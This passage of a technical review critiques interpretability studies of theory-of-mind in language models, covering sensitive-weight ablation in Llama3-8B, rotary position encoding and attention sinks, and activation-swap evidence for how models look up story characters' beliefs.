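For this reason, the experiment can't measure how concentrated theory of mind is. Measuring that would require damaging more and more weights in a fixed order, as with units. The often-quoted 0.001% comes from the range of fractions the researchers chose to try, much as the 1% in the localiser studies came from choosing how many units to silence. In ten of the 14 models, the reported fraction was higher than 0.001%.

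### Public claims about a specialised set

The researchers and their universities have overstated the result. Stevens Institute of Technology announced in a press release, *Mind Readers* (2025), that language models use "a small, specialized set of internal connections" for social reasoning. Petrova likewise wrote that the ability originates from a small and specialised subset of parameters, and took the random control as a sign of their specialised function. The weights are few, but changing them also lowered scores on copying, exam questions and true-belief controls, which is evidence against calling them specialised.

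Denghui Zhang, one of the two senior researchers, gave a more accurate summary in the same press release. He said that models seem to make social inferences using patterns that track word positions and the relationships between words. On this view, the weights help models use context, and changing them impairs reasoning about beliefs because that reasoning depends on context.

His colleague Zhaozhuo Xu hopes the research will lead to models that save energy by activating only the parameters responsible for a given task. The experiment gives little support to this hope, because it shows that altering these weights makes models perform worse, not that models could work without the others. Testing the idea would require switching off most of the remaining weights and checking whether the model could still predict where James will look for his keys. It almost certainly couldn't, since it needs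 many of those weights to process the story at all.

Wu, the lead researcher, went further in a seminar talk, *Sparsity and Scaling*. He said the subtraction was meant to isolate parameters "exclusive to ToM reasoning", and warned that compressing a model could accidentally wipe out its "social circuits". Compression methods either remove weights or store them less precisely, so the worry is reasonable in principle. But the experiment replaced weights selected for their sensitivity, which a good compression method tries to protect. SqueezeLLM, which Wu and colleagues cite for their sensitivity score, keeps a small share of sensitive weights at full precision. Testing compressed models on the stories and on equally hard questions without people in them would show whether compression hurts performance more on the stories.

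No independent replication or detailed critique of the study seems to have appeared by October 2026. Wu's follow-up, DEL-ToM, trains a second model on 20,000 simulated stories to check each step of a language model's reasoning about who believes what, then selects the best of several attempts. It does not examine or alter the language model's weights. Trott and colleagues cite the 2025 study only in passing, as an example of research that could show whether models use the same internal circuits for different kinds of stories about mental states.

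## How the sensitive weights affect position encoding and attention

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way a model encodes word order. In their account, the sensitive weights feed the query and key coordinates where activity is largest. Altering the weights turns the first token's key away from the queries, so attention moves from the first token to others and the model misreads the text. Their measurements show that attention changes, but give little reason to think that the model loses information about position, because these coordinates barely reflect position in a text as short as the story about James's keys.

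### How rotary position encoding works

An attention head scores each earlier token by the inner product of a query and a key. This product alone does not depend on distance, so identical keys five and fifty tokens back would get the same score. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) makes the score depend on distance too. In Llama3-8B, each head's queries and keys have 128 coordinates, which the model groups into 64 pairs. Each pair can be pictured as an arrow in a plane, with a length and a direction. Before comparing a query with a key, the model rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

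Take a single pair that rotates by $\theta$ radians per token. Suppose the query at position $i$ has length $|q|$ and direction $\alpha$, and the key at position $j$ has length $|k|$ and direction $\beta$. Rotation changes the directions to $\alpha + i\theta$ and $\beta + j\theta$ and leaves the lengths alone. The inner product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

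$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big[(\alpha+i\theta)-(\beta+j\theta)\big]=|q|\,|k|\cos\big[(\alpha-\beta)+(i-j)\theta\big]$$

The product depends on the positions only through their difference $i-j$, so moving both tokens 1,000 places further into a text turns both arrows by the same extra angle and leaves the product unchanged. The head's score is the sum of these products over all 64 pairs, divided by $\sqrt{128}$.

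Each pair has its own speed. With pairs numbered $m = 0, 1, \dots, 63$ and a base $b$, the speed is $\theta_m = b^{-2m/128}$ radians per token. Wu and colleagues print a base of 50,000, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own description of the models, gives 500,000. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) lists the same value for Llama3-8B, along with a context length of 8,192 tokens. With that base, the speeds are as follows:

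| Pair | Rotation per token | Rotation over 100 tokens | Tokens for a full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3° | 15.9 turns | 6.3 |
| 10 | 7.4° | 2.0 turns | 49 |
| 20 | 0.95° | 95° | 379 |
| 30 | 0.12° | 12° | 2,950 |
| 39 | 0.019° | 1.9° | 18,700 |
| 40 | 0.016° | 1.6° | 22,900 |
| 63 | 0.00014° | 0.014° | 2.6 million |

Fast pairs let a head pick out a token by its distance. In pair 0, a key's arrow that lines up with the query's at a distance of one token is 57° off at a distance of two. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that always attend to the current token or to the previous one, relying mostly on the fastest pairs. They also proved that a single head without position encoding cannot do this. If a text contains the same token twice in a row, the two keys are identical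 and get equal scores, so neither can receive more than half of the attention.

In a slow pair, the angle hardly changes over a short text, so the pair's contribution to the score depends almost entirely on the arrows' directions before rotation. Those directions come from the tokens' running vectors.

### Sensitive weights at the dominant frequency

In many models with rotary encoding, a few pairs of dimensions are far more active than the rest. The dominant frequency is the rotation speed of the most active pair. In layer 2 of Llama3-8B, Wu and colleagues found the queries' dominant frequency at around pairs 39 and 40, and the sensitive weights clustered around the same pairs.

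Large activity in slow pairs is normal. Barbero and colleagues saw bands of it in Llama 3.1 8B starting near pair 40, and in Gemma 7B at a similar rotation speed. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) gives a rule that large values are expected in pairs that never complete a full turn within the model's context length. In three models with different designs, such pairs made up only about 30% of the total but contained over 90% of the unusually large keys. By this rule, large values in Llama3-8B should lie somewhere in pairs 35 to 63.

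The layer-by-layer evidence for the match between weights and activity is weaker than it looks. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took the three pairs with the most sensitive weights and plotted the one closest to the dominant pair. Three pairs picked at random would include one within five places of pair 39 about 44% of the time. The cluster in layer 2 does not depend on this selection, so the match is probably real at least there.

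Even a real match may have nothing to do with theory of mind, because the method of selection favours it. A query weight ranks higher when the loss has a steeper slope with respect to the query coordinate it feeds. Ignoring the rotation, which is tiny for slow pairs, that slope is

$$e_b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\,k_{j,b}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of the key at position $j$, $k_{j,b}$ is that key's coordinate $b$, and $d_h$ is 128. Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention unchanged, so the slopes $\partial L/\partial s_{ij}$ add up to zero. As a result, only differences between keys affect $e_b$. Where the keys are large and differ strongly from one another, the query weights will tend to get high scores, whether the text is about beliefs, boxes or tax law.

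Subtracting the general mask should remove only some of these. Wu and colleagues could have plotted the web-text weights by frequency too. If those also cluster around pairs 39 and 40, the pattern comes from how the method works with this kind of model rather than from anything about beliefs.

### How a slow pair can produce an attention sink

A head's attention shares must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads attend to an attention sink, usually the token that marks the start of the text.

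Barbero and colleagues worked out how one head in Gemma 7B does it. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, and otherwise it attends to the first token. One of its slow pairs has a query of about (−4.1, 11.3) at every token after the first. The first token's key in that pair is about (−2.5, 1.3), and the other tokens' keys are about (11.2, −3.5). The inner products are:

$$(-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) \approx +24.9, \qquad (-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) \approx -85.5$$

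Dividing by 16, the square root of this head's 256 dimensions, gives +1.6 for the first token and −5.3 for the others. The pair's difference of 6.9 would on its own give the first token about 1,000 times as much attention as any other token. An apostrophe just before the current token still gets a higher total score because of the faster pairs.

Distance barely affects the preference for the first token. Moving one of the other keys 100 tokens further away would change its product with the query, −85.5, by only about 2. The gap between that product and the first token's is 110.

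Jonasson found the same arrangement in a head of Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft. In a text of more than 800 tokens, the dominant slow pair had a positive product for only two keys, the end-of-text marker and the first line break, and these tokens received a large share of the attention. Weakening a slow pair of this kind would weaken the attention sink.

### What the measured angles show

Wu and colleagues measured the average lengths of queries and keys and the angles between them, before and after altering the sensitive weights. The products in this table are approximate and come from multiplying the averages.

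| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the query | 12.95 | 12.76 | −0.19 |
| Length of the first token's key | 4.22 | 3.91 | −0.31 |
| Angle between the query and that key | 66.46° | 69.22° | +2.8° |
| **Approximate product** | **21.8** | **17.7** | **−4.1** |
| Length of the other tokens' keys | 22.48 | 22.19 | −0.3 |
| Angle between the query and those keys | 96.81° | 95.20° | −1.6° |
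| **Approximate product** | **−34.5** | **−25.7** | **+8.9** |

For the first token before the change, for example, the product is $12.95 \times 4.22 \times \cos 66.46° \approx 21.8$.

A product of averages can differ greatly from the average of the products. For example, if a query of length 1 is compared with a key of length 1 at 60° and a key of length 9 at 90°, the dot products are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Multiplying the average key length, 5, by the cosine of the average angle, 75°, gives about 1.3. The figures in the table are therefore only a rough guide to the true average changes.

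If the figures are roughly right, the query's product with the other tokens' keys changed more than its product with the first token's key. The gap between the two products fell from 56.3 to 43.4, and the first token accounts for only about a third of that fall. The other keys are more than five times as long as the first token's, so even a small departure from a right angle produces a large negative product. Wu and colleagues describe these products as close to zero because the angles are close to 90°, and they emphasise the first token because its angle changed more.

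Both products moved towards zero, by 19% for the first token and 26% for the others. This would happen if the alteration weakened a pair like the one in the apostrophe head, which raises the first token's score and lowers the other tokens' scores. The change in the average angle may only reflect one large component getting smaller.

A change of a few degrees can matter because attention depends exponentially on the scores. The gap between the first token's score and the others', after both are divided by $\sqrt{128}$, falls from about 5.0 to 3.8. In a text of 100 tokens where all the other tokens score equally, this would reduce the first token's share of the attention from about 60% to 32%. These percentages are as uncertain as the products used to calculate them, but they show that the proposed mechanism could have a substantial effect.

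In his later seminar talk, Wu went further, saying that the alteration makes the query and the first token's key "nearly orthogonal" and that the sink collapses. But the measured angle only increased from 66° to 69°, which closes about 12% of the gap to a right angle. Even under the rough calculation above, the first token would still get about 46 times as much attention as any other single token.

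### Which attention shifts count

The averages also overstate the typical effect. Wu and colleagues calculated them only for queries at positions where the sink had shifted, which excluded places where the alteration made little difference. They counted a sink as shifted if its attention changed by more than 0.01, so a fall from 60% to 58% would qualify. In layer 10, more than 30% of the sinks shifted by this standard, which Wu and colleagues call a severe disruption. The count alone cannot show that, because a change of two percentage points counts the same as a change of fifty.

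Wu and colleagues' illustration shows a head in the first layer processing the opening of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Before the alteration, this head attended to tokens such as "the" and "of", and afterwards it attended more to commas. They call the new attention incorrect, but nobody knows what this head contributes to the model, so it is hard to say which tokens it should attend to. The illustration also leaves out the division of scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ that Llama performs, so the model's real attention is more evenly spread than shown.

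The last step in the argument, that shifted sinks caused the wrong answers, relies on both occurring in the same altered models. But Wu and colleagues also changed weights in the value, output and feed-forward matrices, and any of these changes could have lowered the scores. One could test this step by altering the weights but forcing every head to use the attention shares it had in the intact model. If the answers about James recovered, the attention shifts would be the cause. The attention results are also averaged over heads, so one cannot tell from them whether the alteration affected the heads that retrieve a character's belief.

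### Do the dominant pairs encode position?

Stevens Institute of Technology announced that language models' social reasoning depends strongly on how they represent word positions. Wu and colleagues argue that altering the sensitive weights overwhelms the positional information in the rotary encoding. They point out that the alteration changed the angle between the query and the first token's key by 2.77°, while the encoding's rotation changed it by 0.11°.

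The rotation's small effect suggests instead that the match between the query and this key lies mostly in slow pairs and depends little on position. If the match lay in fast pairs, rotation would scramble it and the angle would probably move towards 90°, but the angle stayed at about 66°. (Wu and colleagues write elsewhere that the rotation reduces this angle, but in their measurements it rose slightly, from 66.35° to 66.46°.) For the other tokens' keys, the rotation changed the angle by 3.47°, and the alteration reversed less than half of that change.

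Pairs 39 and 40 barely rotate over the length of the story about James's keys, which is shorter than 100 tokens. Over 100 tokens, pair 39 turns by 1.9° and pair 40 by 1.6°, which changes a pair's contribution by at most about 3% of the product of the two lengths. A head could hardly use this to tell whether "drawer" came before or after "cabinet". Even with the base of 50,000 that Wu and colleagues print, neither pair would turn by more than 8°.

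This calculation assumes that 39 and 40 are pair numbers, and there are good reasons to think they are. The formula in the paper numbers pairs, and Barbero and colleagues separately found bands near pair 40 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, which fits this reading. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also states that Llama 3.1 8B pairs coordinate $j$ with coordinate $j+64$, so even if 39 were a single coordinate, it would belong to pair 39. If the model instead paired neighbouring coordinates, coordinates 39 and 40 would belong to pairs 19 and 20, which turn by 95° or more over 100 tokens.

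The same pairs turn even more slowly in Llama 3.1. A table of model settings in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a scaling factor of 8, which the model applies to its slow pairs to handle longer texts. With this factor, pair 40 would turn by only 0.2° over 100 tokens.

Using average queries and keys, Jonasson calculated that removing the Phi-1 head's dominant slow pair would raise the scores at all distances up to about 50 tokens by nearly the same amount, which leaves the attention unchanged. That pair turns by about 3° over 50 tokens, more than pairs 39 and 40 of Llama3-8B do over 100. The pair did matter at longer distances, because without it the head would have attended to some distant tokens.

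Text length helps to reconcile two descriptions of slow pairs. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) describes them as encoding long-range positional relationships, whereas Barbero and colleagues think they mainly carry semantic information. Over Llama3-8B's full context of 8,192 tokens, pair 40 rotates by 129°, enough to distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones. Within a short story, it rotates too little to do this and can distinguish tokens only by the content of their keys. "Semantic" may still be too strong, since the clearest known example separates the first token from all the others regardless of their meaning.

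Barbero and colleagues also tested the role of slow rotation by training two-billion-weight versions of Gemma from scratch. In one version, they left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated. The fastest of those pairs would otherwise have rotated more than three times as fast as Llama's pair 40.

| Version | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| All pairs rotate | 4.463 |
| Slowest quarter unrotated | 4.441 |
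| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.459 |
| No position encoding | 4.859 |

The model did at least as well without the slow rotation, so that rotation was apparently unnecessary. But leaving the fastest quarter of pairs unrotated did no harm either, although those pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens. Perplexity is evidently not very sensitive to which pairs rotate, so this experiment adds only modest support.

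The altered pairs probably influence attention much more through the content of the keys than through position. This is compatible with *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025), which links large query and key values to the use of context in general. The changes may still impair position encoding indirectly. Wu and colleagues altered weights throughout the model, some of which may contribute to faster-rotating pairs, and misdirected attention in early layers could disrupt anything later layers compute.

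Researchers could settle much of this with little compute by leaving all of Llama3-8B's weights intact, stopping the rotation of the dominant pairs in each layer, and testing the model on the stories. If its answers stayed the same, the rotation of those pairs would be irrelevant to the task, and the harm from altering the weights would have to come from something else.

### The copying task does not measure position

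Wu and colleagues also cite the altered models' trouble copying passages of 2 to 100 tokens from Wikipedia. They call the task a test of contextual localisation. Wu concluded in his talk that the models struggle "to retrieve tokens based on position".

The scoring cannot support that conclusion. For an input of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an output $Y$, the score is

$$S = \frac{|\{x_i \mid x_i \in Y\}|}{n}$$

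The score is the share of input tokens that appear anywhere in the output, in any order. If the passage is "James put the keys in the drawer" and the model answers "drawer in James keys the put", all seven input words appear and the score is 100%. Omitting the second "the" doesn't lower the score, and neither would adding 500 irrelevant words at the end. A model that could reproduce the input words but not their order could therefore still score 100%.

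A lower score therefore means that some words were missing from the output. The model may have stopped early, failed to follow the instruction or continued with a different text. It may also have failed to find the right place in the original text, because copying normally requires finding the last word copied and then producing the one after it. This last explanation involves position, but the score can't distinguish it from the others.

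A simple improvement would be to score the same outputs by word order, for instance by counting how many neighbouring pairs of words from the passage are also neighbours in the output. If the altered models produced the right words in the wrong order, that would be evidence of damage to position encoding. If they left words out but kept the rest in order, the problem would more likely be in retrieving content.

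### Jamba is a poor comparison

AI21's Jamba-1.5-Mini is the only model in the study without rotary encoding. When Wu and colleagues altered its sensitive weights, its average score on the theory-of-mind stories rose from 61.81% to 63.44%, and its perplexity fell slightly, from 7.77 to 7.67. They found no fraction of altered weights that lowered the average score. Jamba also has no dominant frequency, and they conclude that the alteration harms the other models by disrupting their rotary encoding.

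However, Jamba differs from the other models in much more than its position encoding. It is a hybrid model in which most layers are state-space layers, which contain no attention. A state-space layer processes a text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size summary of the tokens so far, so it can keep track of their order without any added encoding.

This is a serious problem for the comparison, because the seven kinds of matrix that Wu and colleagues altered belong to attention and feed-forward blocks, not to the state-space layers. They therefore left untouched much of what carries information between tokens in Jamba. The alteration could have failed simply because it missed the parts the model relies on to use context.

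Jamba's scores in some conditions changed much more than its average did. Its score rose from 65.5% to 77% in the no-transfer condition and fell from 50.5% to 41% in the open-container condition. The alteration evidently changed how the model answers, even though the gains outweighed the losses. The average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also barely changed, although that model does use rotary encoding.

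The copying task adds little evidence, because Jamba did badly on longer passages no matter what fraction of its weights Wu and colleagues altered. Testing a single model also cannot show whether the result comes from the missing rotary encoding, the state-space layers, the training data or chance.

To isolate the role of the encoding, researchers need transformers that differ in nothing else. Existing models with other encodings differ in other ways too. GPT-2, for example, adds a learned vector for each position, but it is also older and smaller and does poorly on false-belief stories. The Gemma versions that Barbero and colleagues trained come much closer, because they differ only in which pairs rotate. They may be too weak for the stories about James, as each was trained on only about 42 billion tokens. In that case, researchers could first apply the method to simpler questions about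 what a text says, or train larger models in the same way.

If the sensitive weights matter because of the rotation, the procedure should find no comparably damaging set in the version without position encoding. The version that leaves the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated allows a more specific test. If its sensitive weights cluster in the unrotated pairs, and altering them still weakens the attention sink and lowers the scores, position encoding could not explain the result.

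## Swapping internal states to trace how beliefs are looked up

Damaging part of a model can show that the part is necessary, but not what it contributes. Interchange interventions give more specific evidence. Researchers copy part of the model's internal state from one input into its processing of another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In simple stories about beliefs, these swaps suggest that models mark which character, object and content came first or second, and use these markers to look up the answer. The markers occupy few directions in a model's activity, but those directions can involve many units. Most of the evidence also suggests that the same mechanism handles texts unrelated to minds.

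### One swap with three possible answers

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models pairs of stories such as this one:

| | Original story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with tea |
| Second event | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Bob fills a bottle with water |
| Question | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
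| Right answer | Coffee | Tea |

The model processes both stories. At one layer, the researchers take the running vector at the last token of the second prompt, the colon after "Answer". They write it over the vector at the same place in the original prompt and let the remaining layers finish. The answer then shows what the copied vector contained:

- If the model still answers "coffee", the vector contained nothing that decides between the drinks, or only something that both prompts share, such as Carla's name.
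- If it answers "tea", the vector already contained the answer to the second story.
- If it answers "beer", the vector contained a reference to whichever drink came first. Tea comes first in the second story, and beer comes first in the original.

"Beer" is not the right answer to either story, so it would be a strange result unless the model used such a reference. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. The model apparently uses the reference to retrieve the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

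Setting the same vector to zero would probably have made the answer wrong at all of these layers, without showing that the vector's content changes across them. A swap is also less disruptive, because the copied vector comes from a normal run on a similar text. If the swap had only broken the retrieval, the answers would probably have been a mixture of "beer" and "coffee".

The first drink is in almost the same place in both stories, so the vector could refer to a position in the text rather than to "the first drink". Testing this requires stories that differ in length and wording.

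### Earlier evidence from attention heads

Before these swaps, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) had looked for belief information in the 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk, either in front of her or without her seeing. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." For each head, they trained one classifier to predict whether the statement is true and another to predict whether Noor thinks it is.

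Reality could be decoded from many heads, the best with 97.8% accuracy. For Noor's belief, accuracy was no better than chance for most heads. The ten best heads for her belief were all in layer 10, with accuracies of 76.5% to 78.3%.

Whether Noor agrees with the statement depends jointly on whether it is true and whether she saw the swap. If a head carried these two facts separately, a linear classifier could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, and would fail on half of either the true-belief or the false-belief stories. The ten heads score only slightly above 75%, but the best one does about equally well on both kinds of story (81% and 76%), so the model has probably combined the two facts by that point.

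When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activity of 16 attention heads in a direction found by classifiers, accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. This shows that the direction influences the answer, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the story to the belief.

### How the model looks up a belief

To trace those steps, Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of stories called CausalToM, like the one about Bob and Carla. They could swap the names, containers and contents independently, which is hard to do with ordinary false-belief stories without making them incoherent. In the prompt, they also state that characters have beliefs only about what they did or could observe, and instruct the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container.

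The researchers tested 15 models and analysed the three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They used only stories that the model answered correctly. Their proposed procedure has five steps:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink a marker for whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, whatever their names. The researchers call these markers ordering IDs.
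2. Attention copies the markers of the character and the container to the token for the drink. The vector at "coffee" now contains "second character", "second container" and "second drink".
3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up the markers from their earlier mentions. Attention then carries these markers to the final token.
4. At the final token, the markers for Carla and the cup form a query that matches the key at "coffee". Attention copies the marker "second drink" to the final token.
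5. This marker forms another query, which again matches the key at "coffee". This time, attention copies the word itself.

The researchers use the term "lookback" for steps like the last two. The model copies the same reference to two places, and attention later matches the copies to retrieve what is stored beside one of them. The researchers suggest that this is useful because the story comes before the question, so the model can store each drink with labels and retrieve it only if the question requires it.

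Each step predicts a different result when the researchers swap vectors at different tokens. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the predictions held in these layers:

| Where the researchers swapped vectors | Predicted change | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | Coffee → beer | 20–34 |
| The two drinks | Coffee → beer | 33–38 |
| Final token, before retrieval of the word | Coffee → beer | 34–52 |
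| Final token, after retrieval of the word | Coffee → tea | After 56 |

In the swap at the two drinks, the second story has the same events as the original in the opposite order, so the right answer to both is "coffee". The researchers replace the vector at "beer" with the one at "beer" in the other story, and do the same for "coffee". Each replacement comes from the same word, and both stories have the same answer, yet the model switches to "beer". The proposed procedure explains the switch, because "beer" now has the markers for second place and the question about Carla still points to second place.

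As a further check, the researchers swap the vectors at the characters and containers. If everything else is allowed to adjust, the markers at the drinks and in the question both change, so they still match. The answer should then remain "coffee", and it generally does. The markers no longer match only when the researchers hold the drinks' vectors fixed, and the answer then changes to "beer".

Swapping whole vectors gave the same pattern in the other two models. The procedure also worked in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when the stories had three characters, three containers and three drinks. This result makes it less likely that, in stories with two drinks, the model just switches to the other one.

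### When one character sees another act

In a second version, the story ends with sentences about visibility, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." If Carla can observe Bob, the right answer to what she believes the bottle contains is the drink he poured; otherwise, it is "unknown".

The researchers copied vectors from a story in which one character can observe the other into a story in which she cannot. Copying the vectors at the visibility sentences changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink at layers 10 to 23. Copying them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Neither swap worked alone in the layers between those ranges, but copying both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards.

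Prakash and colleagues explain this with another lookback. In their account, the visibility sentence creates a marker for who sees whom, and one copy stays at that sentence while another moves to later tokens. From layer 24 to layer 31, the model has to match the copies, so changing only one of them fails. They suspect, with only initial evidence, that the match retrieves the observed character's marker, which would let the model look up what Bob did when the question is about Carla.

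The layer results fit this account, but they don't rule out the simpler possibility that attention moves the information directly to the question over several layers. In that case, swapping states at only the visibility sentences or only the question partway through those layers would replace only some of the information and might also fail. The success of the combined swap isn't strong evidence for the account either. Tokens before the visibility sentences can't contain information about them, so swapping nearly all the states from those sentences onward should transfer that information however the model processes it.

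With three characters, all three models could answer the questions when there were no visibility sentences, but none could answer them consistently when those sentences were included.

### The main stories contain no false beliefs

In CausalToM, each character fills one container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character either knows what a container holds or has no belief about it. These stories show how a model retrieves what a character knows, but not how it keeps a false belief separate from reality.

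A model can answer what Carla believes the cup contains by retrieving what the cup contains. The character matters mainly for recognising when the answer should be "unknown". The researchers found a separate marker for the character, and swapping it changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. But a question such as "Did Carla fill the bottle, and if so, with what?" would require combining character and container in the same way, without mentioning belief.

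They therefore repeated some of the swaps with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, which includes false-belief stories such as the one about Noor. In one pair, the answer to Noor's story is "almond milk", the second of two contents, and the answer to an unrelated story is "thrilling plot", the first of two descriptions. Copying the vector at the final token from the unrelated story into Noor's changed the answer to "oat milk", the first of the two contents. This worked at layers 33 to 51, close to the range in CausalToM. The two stories differ in length and subject, so the vector probably does not refer to a fixed place in the text.

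In Noor's story, however, the first content mentioned is also the original one, so the copied vector might represent "the state before the change" rather than "the first state mentioned". A story that mentions the current contents before the original ones would distinguish these possibilities. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because they could not repeat all their experiments with these stories.

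Their evidence also suggests that models track beliefs using general mechanisms. They describe lookbacks as important for reasoning about any text, and they cite earlier studies that found that models use order information to retrieve the properties of objects. Reliance on general mechanisms would also explain why silencing units chosen with belief stories harmed entity tracking so much.

### Order markers and rotary encoding

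An order marker is part of the running vector, whereas rotary position encoding directly changes only the queries and keys. The marker for "second drink" also stays the same whether the drink is 20 or 200 tokens away, so researchers can copy it into a different story and still predict the answer.

A lookback depends on a match between the content of a query and the content of a key, so it could work in the pairs of coordinates that barely rotate over a short story. In Llama3-8B, these include the pairs that Wu and colleagues' sensitive weights feed. They found that altering these weights disturbs attention, which is compatible with damage to lookbacks. Such damage would also hurt performance on copying and true-belief questions, as they observed. Attention that moves away from an attention sink could interfere with any such match between a query and a key.

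To create the markers, a model needs information about which name came first. It might get this from rotary encoding, or from the fact that each token can receive information only from earlier ones. Damage to rotary encoding could therefore affect the markers indirectly, but the swaps do not show where the markers come from.

Nobody has tested whether Wu and colleagues' alterations break lookbacks. The two studies share several small models, but most of these do badly on CausalToM. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets only 35% of the answers right, even without visibility sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be the best candidate for a test, because it gets 72% right and the alterations lowered its average score on Wu and colleagues' stories by 17 points. Researchers could alter its sensitive weights and repeat the swaps. If the markers were still present at the drink tokens but the final token no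 longer retrieved them, the alterations would have damaged the matching rather than the record of order.

### Few directions can involve many units

Swapping a whole vector in Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaces 8,192 coordinates, so it cannot show how much of the vector a marker takes up. To find out, Prakash and colleagues recorded the vector in 500 examples and calculated the 500 main directions in which it varied. They then trained a mask to keep only those directions needed to produce the predicted answer, with a penalty for each one it kept. If $P$ is the matrix that extracts the part of a vector in the kept directions, $h_o$ the vector from the original story and $h_c$ the one from the second story, the new vector is

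$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I-P)h_o$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged.

An example with two units shows how this differs from swapping units. Suppose the original vector is (3, 1), the second is (5, 7), and the marker lies along the diagonal, where both units have the same value. The parts along the diagonal are (2, 2) and (6, 6). Replacing (2, 2) with (6, 6) turns the original vector into (7, 5). The researcher has swapped one direction, but both units have changed, and neither has the value it had in either story.

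In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues gave the number of directions for Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Information | Directions | Share of the 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Markers at the drinks | 14 | 0.2% |
| Markers at the characters and containers | 167 | 2.0% |
| Marker and word at the final token | 9 and 30, not necessarily in that order | 0.1% and 0.4% |

Swapping these directions had much the same effect as swapping the whole vector. The encoding is therefore concentrated, in that a few directions suffice, though exactly how many depends on how strongly the researchers penalised each additional one.

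The numbers don't measure how many units are involved. If a direction were spread evenly over all 8,192 units at that layer, silencing 1% of them would remove 1% of its squared length and leave 99.5% of its length, so the marker would survive almost intact. This could explain why silencing selected units can have little specific effect even though swapping a few directions reliably changes the answer. But the directions might instead depend mainly on a few units, and neither version of the paper reports how evenly they are spread. Removing the most heavily involved units one by one and repeating the swap would show this.

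The marker at the final token serves the same purpose in CausalToM and BigToM, but the researchers found that it lies in significantly different directions in the two datasets. A model may therefore use a different small subspace for each kind of story, rather than one small subspace for all beliefs. The total number of directions across many kinds of story could be much larger than 9 or 30.

### A shared slot and a separate selector

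Some of Steele and colleagues' texts, unlike those in CausalToM, contain a belief that conflicts with reality. One reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers randomised the order of the two statements so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the first or the last colour.

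The researchers looked for the relevant directions with distributed alignment search. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a subspace so that swapping the activations in it between texts changes the answer as intended. The subspaces had eight dimensions, and the researchers tested them on texts not used in training.

One subspace, which they call the value slot, contains the colour. If it stored only beliefs, swapping it should change the answer about Anna more than the answer about reality. It changed both almost equally. The table shows how strongly a subspace trained on one kind of question affected the other kind, as a percentage of its effect on its own kind:

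| Model | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% |

Steele and colleagues summarise the transfer as 89–95%, which slightly overstates the result for OLMo-2-7B, at 89% in one direction and 85% in the other. They treat the 14B model as their main Qwen result because Qwen2.5-7B answered accurately enough on only one of five text samples. Still, the result appeared in three models of about seven billion weights from different developers.

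The model also uses this slot for beliefs that the text does not state. In some stories, it has to infer Carol's belief from which painter she saw. In the models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on stated beliefs controlled the inferred ones, and vice versa, at 74% to 97% of full strength. The two subspaces only partly overlap, in about three directions, and even these are more than 50 degrees apart. That is still far closer than chance, since random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would typically be about 85 degrees apart at their closest.

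The researchers found that a subspace at the end of the query, which they call a router, selects between Anna's belief and reality, a distinction the slot does not make. By default, models complete "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers copied eight directions into this query from a text about someone's belief about a different object, such as that a lamp is green. If those directions contained a colour, the model should output "green". If they selected belief over reality, it should output "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is. It output "blue" every time. The reverse swap, from a text about reality into a question about Anna's belief, always produced "red".

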